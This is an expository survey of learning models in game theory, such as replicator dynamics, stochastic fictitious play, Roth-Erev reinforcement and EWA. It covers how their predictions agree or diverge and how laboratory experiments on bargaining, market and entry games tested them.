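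Even without randomness, the models can predict different behaviour when their steps are large. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, compare three rules that all approach the replicator equation as their steps shrink. With larger steps, the rules can behave very differently, even in symmetric games with two players and two actions each. Suppose a large population chooses between two roads, and the first road's payoff exceeds the second's by 10(1 − 2x) when a share x of drivers use the first. Under the replicator equation, traffic settles into an even split. If drivers use running totals and the logit rule with β = 1, the share on the first road can go from 0.6 to 0.17 and then to 0.99, because everyone overreacts to the last round's traffic.

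### Games in which the models agree

Agreement between models is easiest to prove when a single population plays a symmetric game with two actions. The population can only move towards one action or the other, and any sensible learning rule moves it towards the one with the higher current payoff. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, point out that from any given starting point in such a game, the replicator dynamics and fictitious play both lead to the same equilibrium, though at different speeds. In games of any size, strict equilibria are stable under nearly all learning rules. Dominated actions become rare if perturbations are small.

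Row and Column learn separately, so they could adjust at different speeds and follow different paths. But in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004) found the long-run outcome of stochastic fictitious play for almost all two-player games with two actions each. To classify these games, we add each player's payoffs in (U, L) and (D, R) and subtract those in (U, R) and (D, L). This gives 4 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 4 for Row and 1 + 1 − 2 − 2 = −2 for Column. When the signs differ, as they do here, the game is a rescaled zero-sum game, which means we can make it zero-sum by changing each player's incentives only by a constant factor. When the signs match, it is a rescaled partnership game, which we can similarly adjust to give both players identical payoffs.

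In a rescaled zero-sum game of any size, the perturbed dynamics have a single rest point, and every path converges to it. In a rescaled partnership game, a mixed equilibrium that uses every action is unstable when the perturbation is small, so play normally ends up near a pure equilibrium.

Under the replicator equation, Row and Column circle the equilibrium for ever, but the push away from certainty makes them spiral inwards. With β = 5, the number of rounds played grows nearly eightfold during one small loop, and the players end it about an eighth as far from the rest point as they began. Experimentation in Roth-Erev learning also pulls them inwards, but more weakly if ε is small. More generally, Hopkins proved that if a mixed equilibrium is locally stable under stochastic fictitious play, it is also locally stable under perturbed reinforcement learning. Local stability means that players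 who start close enough to the equilibrium return to it.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved that stochastic fictitious play converges in four classes of games. The first two are zero-sum games and potential games, which include partnership games. The third is games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy, a mix of all the actions that does better against any nearby mix than that mix does against itself. The fourth is supermodular games, in which a player gains more from choosing a higher action when others choose higher actions too.

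The models can also all predict that players will not reach equilibrium. Hopkins's seminar talk *Modelling How People Learn in Games* (2008) gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoff is 1 for a win and −2 or −3 for a loss. The only equilibrium of this game is mixed and is unstable under fictitious play, reinforcement learning and the replicator dynamics.

For mixed equilibria in larger games, the form of the perturbation can determine whether the equilibrium is stable. Hofbauer and Hopkins proved that unless a game is a rescaled zero-sum game, any isolated equilibrium that uses every action is unstable under at least one of the small perturbations they allow. Many of these equilibria are stable under other perturbations, but economists have little evidence about which form describes real people, so they cannot assume that two models with equally small perturbations will agree.

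### When the perturbation is large

The replicator equation and stochastic fictitious play with averaged scores can even predict movement in opposite directions when one action has built up a lead. Suppose U has paid 1 more than D on average in the past but now pays only 0.5 more. Under the replicator equation, the player moves further towards U. Under stochastic fictitious play, the player moves towards D because U's average lead is shrinking. Raising β does not make this effect of the old scores negligible, because in the derivation β multiplies the difference between the old scores as well as the difference between current payoffs. The effect is small compared with payoff differences only where the old scores are nearly equal, as they are close to a mixed equilibrium when β is large.

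Golman and Page examined how much such differences can affect which equilibrium players reach. They compared the replicator dynamics with the best response dynamics, a continuous-time version of fictitious play without the randomness, in which a small share of a population switches to the current best response at every moment. In a three-action game that other economists had used in experiments, the two dynamics led to different equilibria from only a very small fraction of starting points.

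They then constructed games in which the two almost always disagree. The table gives one example, with their parameter N set to 10. Each entry is the payoff to a person who chooses the row's action and meets someone who chooses the column's.

| | Safe | Cooperate | Predator | Prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Cooperate** | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| **Predator** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
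| **Prey** | 0 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

Everyone playing Safe is a strict equilibrium, and so is everyone playing Cooperate. Suppose a quarter of the population starts with each action. Predator earns 25 on average, so under the best response dynamics people switch to it, and the other three actions decline at the same rate. By the time each is down to 2 per cent, Predator earns only 2, the same as Safe. Cooperate earns 1.2, because few cooperators are left. People then switch to Safe and stay there.

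Under the replicator dynamics, cooperators need only do better than average to spread. They start out earning 3.5, while the population averages about 1.4 because the predators' gains and the prey's losses cancel out. Cooperation becomes more profitable as it spreads, and eventually everyone cooperates and earns 11.

As N grows, the share of starting points from which the two dynamics reach the same equilibrium falls to zero. With N = 10, Golman and Page's conditions guarantee that the dynamics reach different equilibria from about a third of starting points. Both equilibria are stable under both dynamics, but stability doesn't determine which one a population will reach. Golman and Page also found a three-action game with the same property, but it needs much more extreme payoffs. Guaranteeing different equilibria from 96 per cent of starting points requires N = 100 and a possible loss of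 nearly a million, while the maximum gain is 2. They admit that such games are unlikely in the real world.

The models can disagree almost completely only if the initial incentives are also misleading. Golman and Page proved that, in such cases, the initial best response is almost never an equilibrium action, provided the equilibrium still resists small invasions as the payoffs become more extreme. In the example, people first rush towards Predator, which nobody plays in the end.

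### Populations that mix rules

When some people reinforce and others best respond, the population can end up somewhere neither group would have gone alone. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* (Golman, 2010) gives a five-action game in which this happens. People learn by copying one another. Under proportional imitation, which leads to the replicator dynamics, they copy an action more often the more it pays, while those who "imitate the best" copy an action only if it is the current best response.

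Action 5 in this game is disastrous, and action 1 does well against it. Everyone playing the same action is a strict equilibrium if that action is 2, 3 or 4, but action 2 does very badly against actions 3 and 4. Under "imitate the best", people switch quickly to action 1 and abandon all the others at the same rate. When action 1 stops doing well, so few people play 3 or 4 that action 2 becomes the best response and takes over. Under proportional imitation, people give up action 5 faster than actions 3 and 4, so enough of them still play 3 and 4 to stop action 2 from taking over, and everyone ends up playing action 3. When each person sometimes uses one rule and sometimes the other, actions 3 and 4 again stop action 2. But action 4 does better than action 3 against action 1, and this early advantage now decides the outcome, so everyone ends up playing action 4.

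Golman proved that this happens with any mixture of the two rules, even one that is 99 per cent imitate the best, if the payoffs are extreme enough. If a fifth of the population starts on each action, one condition in the proof requires the payoff parameter to exceed about 1,300 for an even mixture of the rules, and about 10^362 if people use proportional imitation only 1 per cent of the time. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so milder payoffs might produce the same outcome. Still, the theorem gives little reason to expect a few unusual learners to redirect an ordinary laboratory group.

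### The long run and the laboratory

Two models can make the same long-run prediction and still predict different behaviour in an experiment. In Row and Column's game, a small loop around the equilibrium takes about 10.3 units of the replicator equation's time. If Row's propensities start at 5 and 5 and she earns about 2 a round, basic Roth-Erev learning covers only 1.5 units in 100 rounds and 2.3 in 500, so she would still be in her first swing towards U or just past it. With β = 5, stochastic fictitious play covers more than 20 units in 100 rounds, enough for the push to bring play close to the model's rest point.

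Forgetting removes much of this difference in learning speed. In the three-parameter version with φ = 0.1, the step size barely shrinks, and Row covers about 10 units or more in 100 rounds. Estimating φ and β from data can therefore make the two models learn at similar speeds, which is one reason they are hard to distinguish in experiments. Roth and Erev intended their simulations to describe the intermediate term, before any theorem about the long run applies.

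Play can even move away from its final outcome at first. In Duffy and Hopkins's market entry game, six players choose whether to enter a market in each round. Staying out pays $8, and entering pays $8 + 2(2.1 − m), where m is the number who enter, so entry pays more than $8 only if at most two players enter. In one mixed equilibrium, each player enters with probability 0.22. Duffy and Hopkins proved that neither Roth-Erev learning nor stochastic fictitious play with a large β will settle there. Under both models, two players eventually enter always or almost always, and the other four stay out. But the mixed equilibrium is a saddle point, which attracts play from some directions and repels it in others, so players can approach it for many rounds before they start to split into these two groups.

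Duffy and Hopkins simulated the models before running the experiment and expected subjects to move markedly towards sorting within 100 rounds. They found that running 150 rounds instead would make little difference, because learning slows down. In three sessions, subjects saw only their own payoffs, which is all the information Roth-Erev learning uses. These groups moved towards sorting mainly near the end, and none had sorted completely by round 100.

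## How well does Roth-Erev learning predict what people do?

Roth and Erev tested their rule on three games in which theory predicts that one side will take almost everything. Laboratory subjects came to play two of the games roughly as predicted, but not the third. Roth and Erev wanted to know whether one learning rule could account for both results.

The prediction is a perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium that doesn't depend on a threat a player would be unwilling to carry out. In the ultimatum game, a responder might threaten to refuse any demand above half. But once the proposer demands more than that, refusing leaves the responder with nothing, so a responder who cares only about money accepts. The proposer therefore demands all or nearly all of the sum.

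### Ten rounds in four countries

The bargaining and market data came from an experiment that Roth, Prasnikar, Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir ran in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. In the ultimatum game, pairs of subjects divided 1,000 tokens. In the market game, usually nine buyers bid for an object worth 1,000 tokens to each buyer and nothing to the seller, who could accept or reject the highest bid. Competition drives the price to 995 or 1,000 in perfect equilibrium. Subjects played ten rounds in the same role with changing opponents.

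In the market, the first bids were widely spread. By the tenth round, the share of bids at the highest feasible prices ranged from almost 40 to over 70 per cent across the four countries. Two bids of 1,000 are enough to fix the price at that level, and all four countries reached the equilibrium.

In the ultimatum game, the most common demand in the first round was 500 in all four countries. By the tenth round it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia, but it had risen to 600 in Israel, and in Japan the most common demands were 550 and 600. Demands were still far from 1,000, and they differed more between countries than they had in the first round.

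The third game, which Prasnikar and Roth ran, is best shot, the game from earlier in which only the larger of two contributions to a common project counts. A project of four units is worth $3.70 to each player, and every unit costs its contributor $0.82. A fifth unit would add only $0.80. If the first player contributes nothing, the second does best by contributing four units, which earns her $0.42 and the first player $3.70. By the tenth round this was the most common outcome, whether or not subjects knew each other's payoffs.

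### Simulations from random starting points

The simulations used the simplified ultimatum game described earlier, with demands from 1 to 9 out of 10, and a simplified market in which buyers chose among eleven prices from 0.25 to 9.75. Roth and Erev first drew the initial propensities at random, so that any difference in results would come from the games themselves.

Simulated buyers moved quickly to 9.75. In the best-shot game, the median probability that the first player contributed nothing had passed 90 per cent by round 300. Second players learned more slowly. They had 27 response rules to choose from, and those rules differed little in what they earned.

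In Roth and Erev's simulations of the ultimatum game, demands usually stayed well below 9 in the version with a cutoff. They ran 100 simulations of this version for 100,000 rounds each. At the end, the most common demand was 6 in 23 simulations, 7 in 19, 5 in 18 and 9 in only 5. The proposer had settled on a single demand in 35 simulations, and that demand was 9 in only three of them. In the version with experimentation and forgetting, the most common demand after 100,000 rounds was 8 in 80 simulations and 9 in 12, and in five longer simulations it reached 9 by round 1,000,000. The two versions behaved much alike for thousands of rounds before they diverged.

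### Why the same rule stops short in one game

Roth and Erev explain the ultimatum result by comparing how fast the two sides learn. Suppose all nine demands are equally likely, and so are the nine limits a responder might set. A demand of 5 succeeds five times in nine and earns 2.78 on average, while a demand of 9 succeeds once in nine and earns 1. A responder who accepts everything earns 5.00 on average, and one who refuses only demands of 9 earns 4.89, because she loses only 1 in the one round in nine when the proposer demands 9.

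On average, the rule shifts the odds between two actions at a rate proportional to the difference in their payoffs. Proposers therefore abandon 9 in favour of 5 about sixteen times as fast as responders learn to accept 9 (a difference of 1.78 against 0.11). The imbalance then grows, because once proposers demand 9 in only one round in a hundred, accepting it earns the responder an average of just 0.01 extra a round. She has almost no chance to learn that refusing lowers her payoff, and proposers rarely find out whether she has started to accept.

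In the market, a low bid earns nothing if anyone bids more. Suppose each of ten buyers bids 9.75 with probability 0.1 and 9 otherwise. The winning bid is 9.75 in 65 per cent of rounds, because only one buyer needs to choose it. Winning at 9.75 yields a profit of only 0.25, compared with 1 for winning at 9, but bids of 9.75 still earn 32 per cent of all the buyers' profits while making up 10 per cent of their bids. Buyers therefore bid 9.75 more often. When bids of 9.75 make up 30 per cent of the total, they earn 90 per cent of the profits.

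The market simulations used a slightly different rule from the others. Because subjects found out the winning price, Roth and Erev had all ten buyers add a tenth of the winner's profit to their propensity for that price. Losing buyers could therefore learn from someone else's success, which the basic rule doesn't allow. If the buyers have identical propensities, each price receives the same reinforcement on average as under the basic rule, but the buyers' propensities change together and luck matters less.

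Play in the best-shot game reaches its extreme outcome because the first player has so little to lose by contributing nothing. She earns $0.42 if she pays for four units herself, and $3.70 if she contributes nothing and the second player responds with four units. Contributing nothing is therefore the better choice if the second player responds this way more than 11 per cent of the time. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, a proposer who can be sure of getting 5 should demand 9 only if that demand succeeds more than 56 per cent of the time.

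### Simulations from observed starting points

Roth and Erev then set the initial propensities to match what subjects had done in the first two rounds of each experiment. After that, the simulated players responded only to one another. The table compares the simulated ultimatum results with the data. The simulations use the version of the model with experimentation and forgetting, and demands are out of 10.

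| | Subjects' most common demand, round 10 | Simulated average demand, round 10 | Median round in which the simulated mode moved from 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 6 | 5.49 | 4 |
| Japan | 5.5 and 6 | 5.16 | 627 |
| United States | 5 | 5.10 | 429 |
| Slovenia | 5 | 5.01 | after 1,000 |

The simulations for Israel and Slovenia separated because proposers in the two countries started with different demands. Given how often responders refused in the first two rounds, a demand of 6 earned more than a demand of 5 in both countries (about 5.5 against 4.6 in Israel, and 4.9 against 4.1 in Slovenia). But 37 per cent of Israeli proposers began at 5 and 28 per cent at 6, compared with 60 and 20 per cent in Slovenia. The Slovenian simulations therefore had to shift much further to reach a demand of 6, and learning slowed down before they did.

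The model does less well for Japan, where it predicts behaviour close to that of the Americans. The simplified game has no demand of 5.5, so it leaves out part of what Japanese subjects did. Some of the starting values are also uncertain. For example, the estimate of how often American responders would refuse a demand of 7 or more comes from only six such demands.

In the other two games the model moved in the right direction but too slowly. After ten rounds, simulated American buyers bid 9.75 only 8 per cent of the time and simulated Slovenian buyers 18 per cent, but close to 40 per cent or more of real bids in every country were at the top. The simulations needed about 100 rounds to reach the level the quickest subjects reached in ten. In the best-shot game with full information, simulated first players contributed nothing about 78 per cent of the time in round 10, but every real first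 player had learned to contribute nothing by then.

The best-shot simulations reproduced the effect of information, even though the rule makes no use of the other player's payoffs. When subjects knew both payoff tables, first players contributed zero in 59 per cent of their early choices, compared with 33 per cent when subjects knew only their own. Simulations that started from these different points also approached equilibrium at different speeds. Roth and Erev infer that the extra knowledge may have mattered mainly in the first round. In round 10 of the partial-information simulations, however, second players responded to less than 20 per cent of zero contributions by contributing four units. This was too rare for the equilibrium outcome to be the most common one, although it was the most common among subjects.

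### Judging a model by its intermediate term

Roth and Erev argue that economists should judge learning models by the intermediate term, which begins when the learning curve flattens. In their simulations, the curve flattened after tens of rounds. They give two reasons for caring less about what happens as time goes to infinity.

The first reason is that few real situations last long enough. Roth had studied several labour markets that hire once a year, and none had run for more than fifty years without a change large enough to turn it into a different game. The second is that every model leaves out small influences. These hardly matter while people are learning quickly, but they may determine how behaviour changes once learning has almost stopped. There is therefore little reason to trust a model's prediction for round 1,000,000, even if its prediction for round 10 was good.

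The argument explains why it doesn't matter much that one version ends at a demand of 6 and another at 9. But it also means that part of the evidence is easy to match, because any rule that nearly stops changing after a few dozen rounds will leave ultimatum demands close to where they began. In the United States and Slovenia the most common demand never changed, so a model with no learning would have predicted that too. The market and best-shot games are a harder test because subjects changed their behavior a lot in ten rounds.

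### Fairness as a rival explanation

Many economists explain ultimatum bargaining without any learning. They argue that responders refuse small offers because they would rather get nothing than be treated unfairly, and that proposers ask for less because they expect this. Refusing is then a preference rather than a mistake, so experience should not remove it. The same preferences are compatible with the market result, because a buyer who bids low loses to another buyer and cannot make the outcome fairer.

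The best-shot game is harder to reconcile with the fairness explanation. Second players contributed four units and kept about a tenth of the gains, a share that ultimatum responders often refuse. In the first two rounds in Israel, ultimatum responders turned down five of the seven demands closest to 9. A defender can reply that the first player in the best-shot game has no fair option that pays well. If she contributes four units herself, the same unequal payoffs result with the roles reversed. An ultimatum proposer could have offered half, so responders have more reason to resent a smaller offer.

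The two explanations can both be right. Roth and Erev's simulations take the initial tendency to refuse from the data without explaining it. Concern for fairness may be the source, while slow learning explains why refusals persist among people who would earn more by accepting. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could have responders face a demand of 9 in every round. If only learning matters, they should accept more and more often. But ten rounds would be too few for this test, because a responder who starts with a total propensity of 10 and one chance in nine of accepting would reach a probability of only about 0.22 by then.

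### Twelve games with mixed equilibria

In their 1998 study, Erev and Roth turned to longer experiments on games where fairness matters less. They used 12 games with a unique mixed equilibrium, each played for more than 100 rounds. Four came from Suppes and Atkinson (1960), one came from a new 500-round experiment of their own, and the rest came from experiments by Malcolm and Lieberman, O'Neill, Rapoport and Boebel, and Ochs. Some subjects knew the payoff table and others didn't, and in Ochs's three games they chose how often to play each action over the next ten rounds.

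Equilibrium and Roth-Erev learning can predict different behaviour in Ochs's games. Row earns X if both players choose A and 1 if both choose B, while Column earns 1 if their choices differ. Ochs set X to 1, 4 and 9. In equilibrium, Row chooses A half the time in all three games, while Column chooses A 50, 20 and 10 per cent of the time as X rises. In the three-parameter version of Roth-Erev learning, which adds forgetting and experimentation, Row's choices depend on Row's own payoffs. With an experimentation parameter of 0.2 and X = 9, the model settles where Row chooses A about 74 per cent of the time and Column about 27 per cent.

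Erev and Roth divided each experiment into blocks of rounds and compared the predicted share of each action with the observed share. They measured error by the mean squared deviation. If a model predicts that subjects will choose an action 60 per cent of the time and they choose it 70 per cent of the time, the squared deviation for that block is 0.1², or 0.01. Erev and Roth averaged the squared deviations within each game and then over the 12 games.

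They first looked for the parameter values that best fitted all the games together. Because this comparison favors models with more parameters, they also estimated the parameters on 11 games and used them to simulate the twelfth, repeating this for every game. The simulations did not use the subjects' choices in the game being simulated, so an early error could carry through to the last round.

Erev and Roth found that equilibrium did worst on both tests. Even the one-parameter model, which leaves only the strength of the initial propensities free, beat it robustly. Adding forgetting and experimentation, which makes a three-parameter model, improved the predictions further. Probabilistic fictitious play, a four-parameter version of stochastic fictitious play, also predicted better than the one-parameter model, but not as well as the three-parameter one. The reinforcement models still made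 sizable errors. A later model with a reference point typically missed by a little over 8 percentage points on the same 12 games.

It is also hard to know how far the ranking applies to other games. Erev and colleagues later pointed out that equilibrium predicted much worse in the games chosen by some experimenters than in those chosen by others. An experimenter who wants to expose a weakness in equilibrium will pick a game that does so, and results from such games are weak evidence of how well equilibrium predicts in an average game.

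### What is a prediction worth?

Erev and colleagues therefore chose the games for their 500-round experiment at random. They had a computer draw four winning probabilities for each game and kept the game if its only equilibrium was mixed, which happens in about a third of such draws. They estimated the models' parameters from 30 games, each played by one pair of subjects, and tested the predictions on another 10 games, each played by nine pairs.

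They also wanted a better way to express the results. With enough data, a statistical test will reject any simple model of behaviour, and a mean squared error of 0.03 is hard to interpret. So they asked how many pairs of subjects they would have to watch play a game before the pairs' average behaviour predicted the next pair's as well as the model does. They call this the model's equivalent number of observations, or ENO.

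Suppose that people playing a certain game typically differ from the average for that game by 20 percentage points, and that a model's prediction is 10 points away from that average. The average of four observed players is also typically off by 10 points, since 20/√4 = 10. The model is therefore worth four observations. In general, let S² be the variance between people who play the same game and M the model's mean squared error in predicting individuals. M includes the variance between people, which no model of the average can remove, so the model's own squared error is M − S². The average of m people has a squared error of S²/m. Setting the two equal gives

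ENO = S²/(M − S²)

For the first 100 rounds, S² was 0.03204 and the reinforcement model's M was 0.03290, so its ENO was 0.03204/(0.03290 − 0.03204), or about 37. Players typically differed from the average for their game by 18 percentage points. The model's prediction missed that average by about 3 points, and the equilibrium prediction missed it by about 21.

| ENO, in pairs of players | First 100 rounds | Last 100 rounds | All 500 rounds |
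|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.74 | 1.36 | 0.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.4 | 12.7 | 13.6 |

Equilibrium predictions improve as players gain experience, but even in the last 100 rounds they are less accurate than the average of two observed pairs. The reinforcement model predicts better than the average of ten pairs in every column. Someone who had watched nine pairs play the first 100 rounds and wanted to forecast a tenth should give the model about 80 per cent of the weight, based on the formula ENO/(ENO + m), where m is the number of pairs watched. The formula assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the sampling errors.

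The ENO of 37 is very imprecise, because it depends on a difference of 0.00086 between two estimates and each observed average comes from only nine players. The standard error of that difference is about 0.001 by a rough calculation, so the true ENO could easily be 15 or several hundred. The corresponding difference for equilibrium is 0.043, which is far too large to be due to chance. A high ENO can also mean that people vary a lot, because each observed pair is then less useful to a forecaster.

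The model in this study also differed from the original Roth-Erev rule. It reinforces only the action taken, but it keeps a running average for each action instead of a total. After each round, the chosen action's average moves a quarter of the way towards the latest payoff, and the model uses the logit rule to choose the next action. Its success supports the idea that people respond mainly to what they have earned, but gives less support to the original rule's assumption that they add up payoffs and choose in proportion to the totals. By the last 100 rounds, a form of fictitious play predicted behaviour better than this model.

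### When the payoffs change

In all these experiments, the payoffs stayed the same throughout. Shor (2001), in *Learning to Respond*, examined what happens when payoffs change, using data from an experiment with Friedman, Shenker and Sopher. Each subject set a slider between 0 and 100 for ten minutes and saw her payoff every second, for a total of 600 rounds. All she knew about the payoff formula was that it might change.

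For 56 subjects, the best setting was 40, which paid 60. After seven minutes the formula changed, and 40 paid about 89 while the new best setting, 60, paid 100. The median subject found the new best setting within 100 seconds. For another 22 subjects, the change came after five minutes and did not affect what 40 paid, so they could notice the change only by trying higher settings. They also adapted, but took slightly longer.

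The basic Roth-Erev model hardly responds to such a change. Suppose a simulated player has earned 50 a second on average, so her propensities add up to about 21,000 after seven minutes. Over the remaining three minutes, the odds of her choosing 60 instead of 40 rise by only about 7 per cent. The old setting also pays more than before, so she keeps reinforcing it. She fails to adapt because learning in the model slows with experience, a feature Roth and Erev built in to match the power law of practice.

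Shor grouped the settings into ten options and scored each model by its squared error in predicting individual choices. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random among the ten options scores 0.900. The table gives the scores for the first treatment, with parameters chosen to fit all 56 subjects together.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Roth-Erev | 0.829 | 0.906 |
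| With forgetting and experimentation | 0.826 | 0.859 |
| Basic, with propensities reset after the change | 0.822 | 0.861 |
| Random choice | 0.900 | 0.900 |

After the change, the basic model predicted slightly worse than random guessing. The same was true when Shor used these parameter values to predict the second group, where the model scored 0.918 after the change. Adding forgetting and experimentation improved its predictions. A model in which people stay with any action with a high enough payoff predicted both groups even better over the whole ten minutes, but it scored 0.879 for the first group after the change, worse than the model with forgetting and experimentation.

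These were one-person decisions, and the subjects had reason to watch for a change. The models also treated the ten options as unrelated, whereas a person who finds that 50 pays more than 40 may well try 60 next. The idea of a reset came from several subjects, who told the experimenters that they had ignored their earlier payoffs once the situation seemed different. Because the payoffs contained no noise, a single surprising payoff was enough to reveal the change. In a game, a surprising payoff may mean only that the opponent has chosen differently this time, so a model with resets would need a rule for deciding when the old evidence no longer applies.

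## Can experiments tell the learning models apart?

In theory, reinforcement and belief learning often move average choices in the same direction. They differ in the weight a player gives to foregone payoffs, which is the parameter δ in the EWA model. Camerer and Ho fitted EWA to part of the data from three sets of experimental data and used the fitted parameters to predict the rest. Their estimates were generally around 0.5 for δ, between 0.8 and 1 for φ, and anywhere from zero to φ for ρ. They generally rejected both cumulative reinforcement and weighted fictitious play, although belief models did better in some constant-sum games.

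Testing models on held-back data guards against favoring one that fits well only because it has more parameters to adjust, but not against errors that affect the fitted and held-back data in the same way, such as treating different people as identical. Other researchers ran similar comparisons and reached different conclusions.

### Contests with different winners

Feltovich (2000), in *Reinforcement-based vs. Belief-based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric-information Games*, ran a new experiment on games with several stages in which one player knows something the other does not. Both the reinforcement and belief models predicted that play would circle the equilibrium much more visibly than it would approach it, and the subjects' behaviour was consistent with this. The reinforcement model did better than every version of the belief model on some quantitative criteria, but worse than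 at least one version on others. In the other published experiments Feltovich examined, which model did better again depended on the experiment and the criterion, though both usually did better than equilibrium.

Reasonable criteria can rank models differently even when their predictions are very simple. Suppose a player chooses A in nine rounds out of ten. One model gives A a probability of 0.99 in every round, and another gives it 0.75. The first has the smaller mean squared error (0.098 against 0.113). But the second has the higher likelihood, meaning that it gives a higher probability to the whole series of choices, because the first gives a probability of only 0.01 to the one choice that wasn't A.

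Sometimes very different models predict almost equally well. Sarin and Vahid (1999), in *Predicting How People Play Games: A Simple Dynamic Model of Choice*, used the 12 games with mixed equilibria that Erev and Roth had collected to test a model in which players never randomise. The player assesses what each action will pay and always chooses the action with the highest assessment. She then moves that assessment a fraction λ of the way towards the payoff she received. If she values U at 3 and D at 2, λ is 0.1 and U keeps paying 1, she plays U seven times before its assessment falls below 2, and then switches to D.

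The table gives each model's typical error, in percentage points, in predicting the share of choices in a block of rounds. This error is the square root of the mean squared deviation that Sarin and Vahid report. Each learning model uses the parameter values that best fit all 12 games together.

| | Free parameters | All 12 games | O'Neill's game | Erev and Roth's 500-round game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
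| Payoff assessment | 1 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| Basic Roth-Erev | 1 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Roth-Erev with forgetting and experimentation | 3 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| Probabilistic fictitious play | 4 | 8.4 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 18.9 | 3.7 | 24.7 |

The payoff-assessment model tracks something like an average of payoffs, while the basic Roth-Erev model adds them up, and the two make opposite assumptions about randomness. Yet their errors over the 12 games are almost the same, and are even closer when the modeller fits the parameters to 11 games and predicts the twelfth, with mean squared deviations of 0.0101 and 0.0102. We can therefore learn little from averages over blocks of rounds about which assumptions are right.

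The choice of game matters more. In O'Neill's game, where each player has four actions, equilibrium predicted better than any of the learning models. Sarin and Vahid confirmed this by testing, round by round, whether the choices of all 25 players in each role could have come from each model. A correct model should fail about 5 per cent of these tests. Equilibrium failed 9 of the 105 tests for the row players, while each of the two one-parameter learning models failed about 30. In the 500-round game, equilibrium failed 153 of the 500 tests for the row players, while the learning models failed about 50.

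Sarin and Vahid could reduce their model's typical error to 6.6 points by choosing a separate λ for each game. The best values ranged from 0.004, where a player barely responds to a payoff, to 0.979, where she remembers almost nothing except the last payoff from each action. People are unlikely to learn so differently in games of the same general kind, so λ is probably making up for something the model leaves out.

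### Asking players what they believe

Belief models have a disadvantage in these comparisons. A modeller can observe the payoffs that a reinforcement learner uses, but usually has to guess a player's beliefs from the opponent's past choices. Nyarko and Schotter (2000), in *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, asked players for their beliefs directly. Their subjects played a game with two actions, Green and Red, for 60 rounds. Before each choice, they wrote down the probability that the opponent would choose each colour.

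Subjects earned money for these forecasts under a quadratic scoring rule, which reduces the payment in proportion to the squared error. A subject who thinks Red has a probability of 0.7 therefore maximises her expected payment by writing 0.7. The stated-belief model calculates the expected payoff of each colour from the written forecast and applies the logit choice rule.

In the table, a model's score for choices is the mean squared difference between its predicted probability and the actual choice, so a model that always predicts one half scores 0.25. The score for changes compares the round-to-round change in the prediction with the change in the subject's choice. Lower scores are better. Under each kind of matching, 28 subjects played.

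| | Choices, fixed matching | Choices, random matching | Changes, fixed matching | Changes, random matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 0.126 | 0.121 | 0.255 | 0.219 |
| EWA | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.477 | 0.344 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 0.206 | 0.182 | 0.436 | 0.320 |
| Fictitious play | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.512 | 0.354 |
| Basic Roth-Erev | 0.247 | 0.235 | 0.527 | 0.370 |

The stated-belief model did best by a wide margin, while the basic Roth-Erev model under fixed matching was hardly better than a coin toss. Under fixed matching, the stated-belief model beat EWA on both measures for 22 of the 28 subjects and Roth-Erev learning on both for 20, so the gap was not due to a few unusual people. Extra parameters don't explain it either, because the stated-belief model has only two.

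The result gives belief learning only limited support, because the winning model does not explain where beliefs come from. It uses the beliefs that subjects wrote down just before choosing, information the other models do not use. When Nyarko and Schotter instead constructed beliefs from the opponent's past choices, EWA predicted choices better than either form of fictitious play. The written beliefs changed much more sharply from round to round than a weighted average of past choices does. So people seem to respond to their beliefs, but they do not form them as fictitious play assumes.

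Some subjects may also have decided to play Red first and then written down a belief that justified it. Nyarko and Schotter ran a third experiment without the belief questions, and the other models fitted about as well. This suggests that the questions did not change how people played, but it cannot show whether the belief or the decision came first.

### An open competition

Researchers who compare models usually know the data in advance and choose the rival models themselves. In 2010, three researchers in economics and psychology avoided both problems by publishing the results of one experiment and inviting anyone to predict the results of a second. In each game, four people decided for 50 rounds whether to enter a market or stay out. Entry paid less when more people entered, and a random gamble also affected the payoff. Players did not know the payoff rule, but after each round they saw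 the payoff they had earned and the forgone payoff from the other choice. The organisers drew 40 games at random for the first experiment and 40 more for the second.

Contestants had to predict how often people entered, how much they earned and how often they switched, without seeing any choices from the second experiment. The organisers also fitted several standard models to the first 40 games, using a score that averages the errors on these measures, so lower is better. A reinforcement model scored 11.1, stochastic fictitious play 7.6, EWA 6.6 and the organisers' own best model 1.5.

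That model assumes that people rely on small samples of experience. In some rounds, a player explores. In others, she repeats her last choice, and she is more likely to do so if recent payoffs have not surprised her. Otherwise, she recalls between one and three past rounds, with extra weight on the latest. For each action, she averages what it earned or would have earned in those rounds and combines this with the action's average over all rounds. She then chooses the action with the higher combined value.

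A small sample often misses rare events. In one of the games, the gamble added 20 to the payoff from entry with probability 0.82 and otherwise subtracted 90. Three rounds drawn at random contain no loss of 90 about 55 per cent of the time, and entry then usually looks better than staying out. Subjects entered 55 per cent of the time in the last 25 rounds, compared with 22 per cent in the symmetric equilibrium. This lowered their expected payoff by an average of about 3 points a round compared with staying out. A player who relied on her average payoff over all rounds would have noticed sooner that staying out was better.

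Twenty-two teams took part. The winners, Wei Chen and three colleagues at National Taiwan University, describe their model in *Bounded Memory, Inertia, Sampling and Weighting Model for Market Entry Games*. They kept the organisers' model but limited players' samples to the last six rounds. This change reduced the score on the second set of games from 1.17 to 1.02. When Chen and colleagues swapped the roles of the two sets, the new assumption still improved the predictions, although the best parameter values changed a lot.

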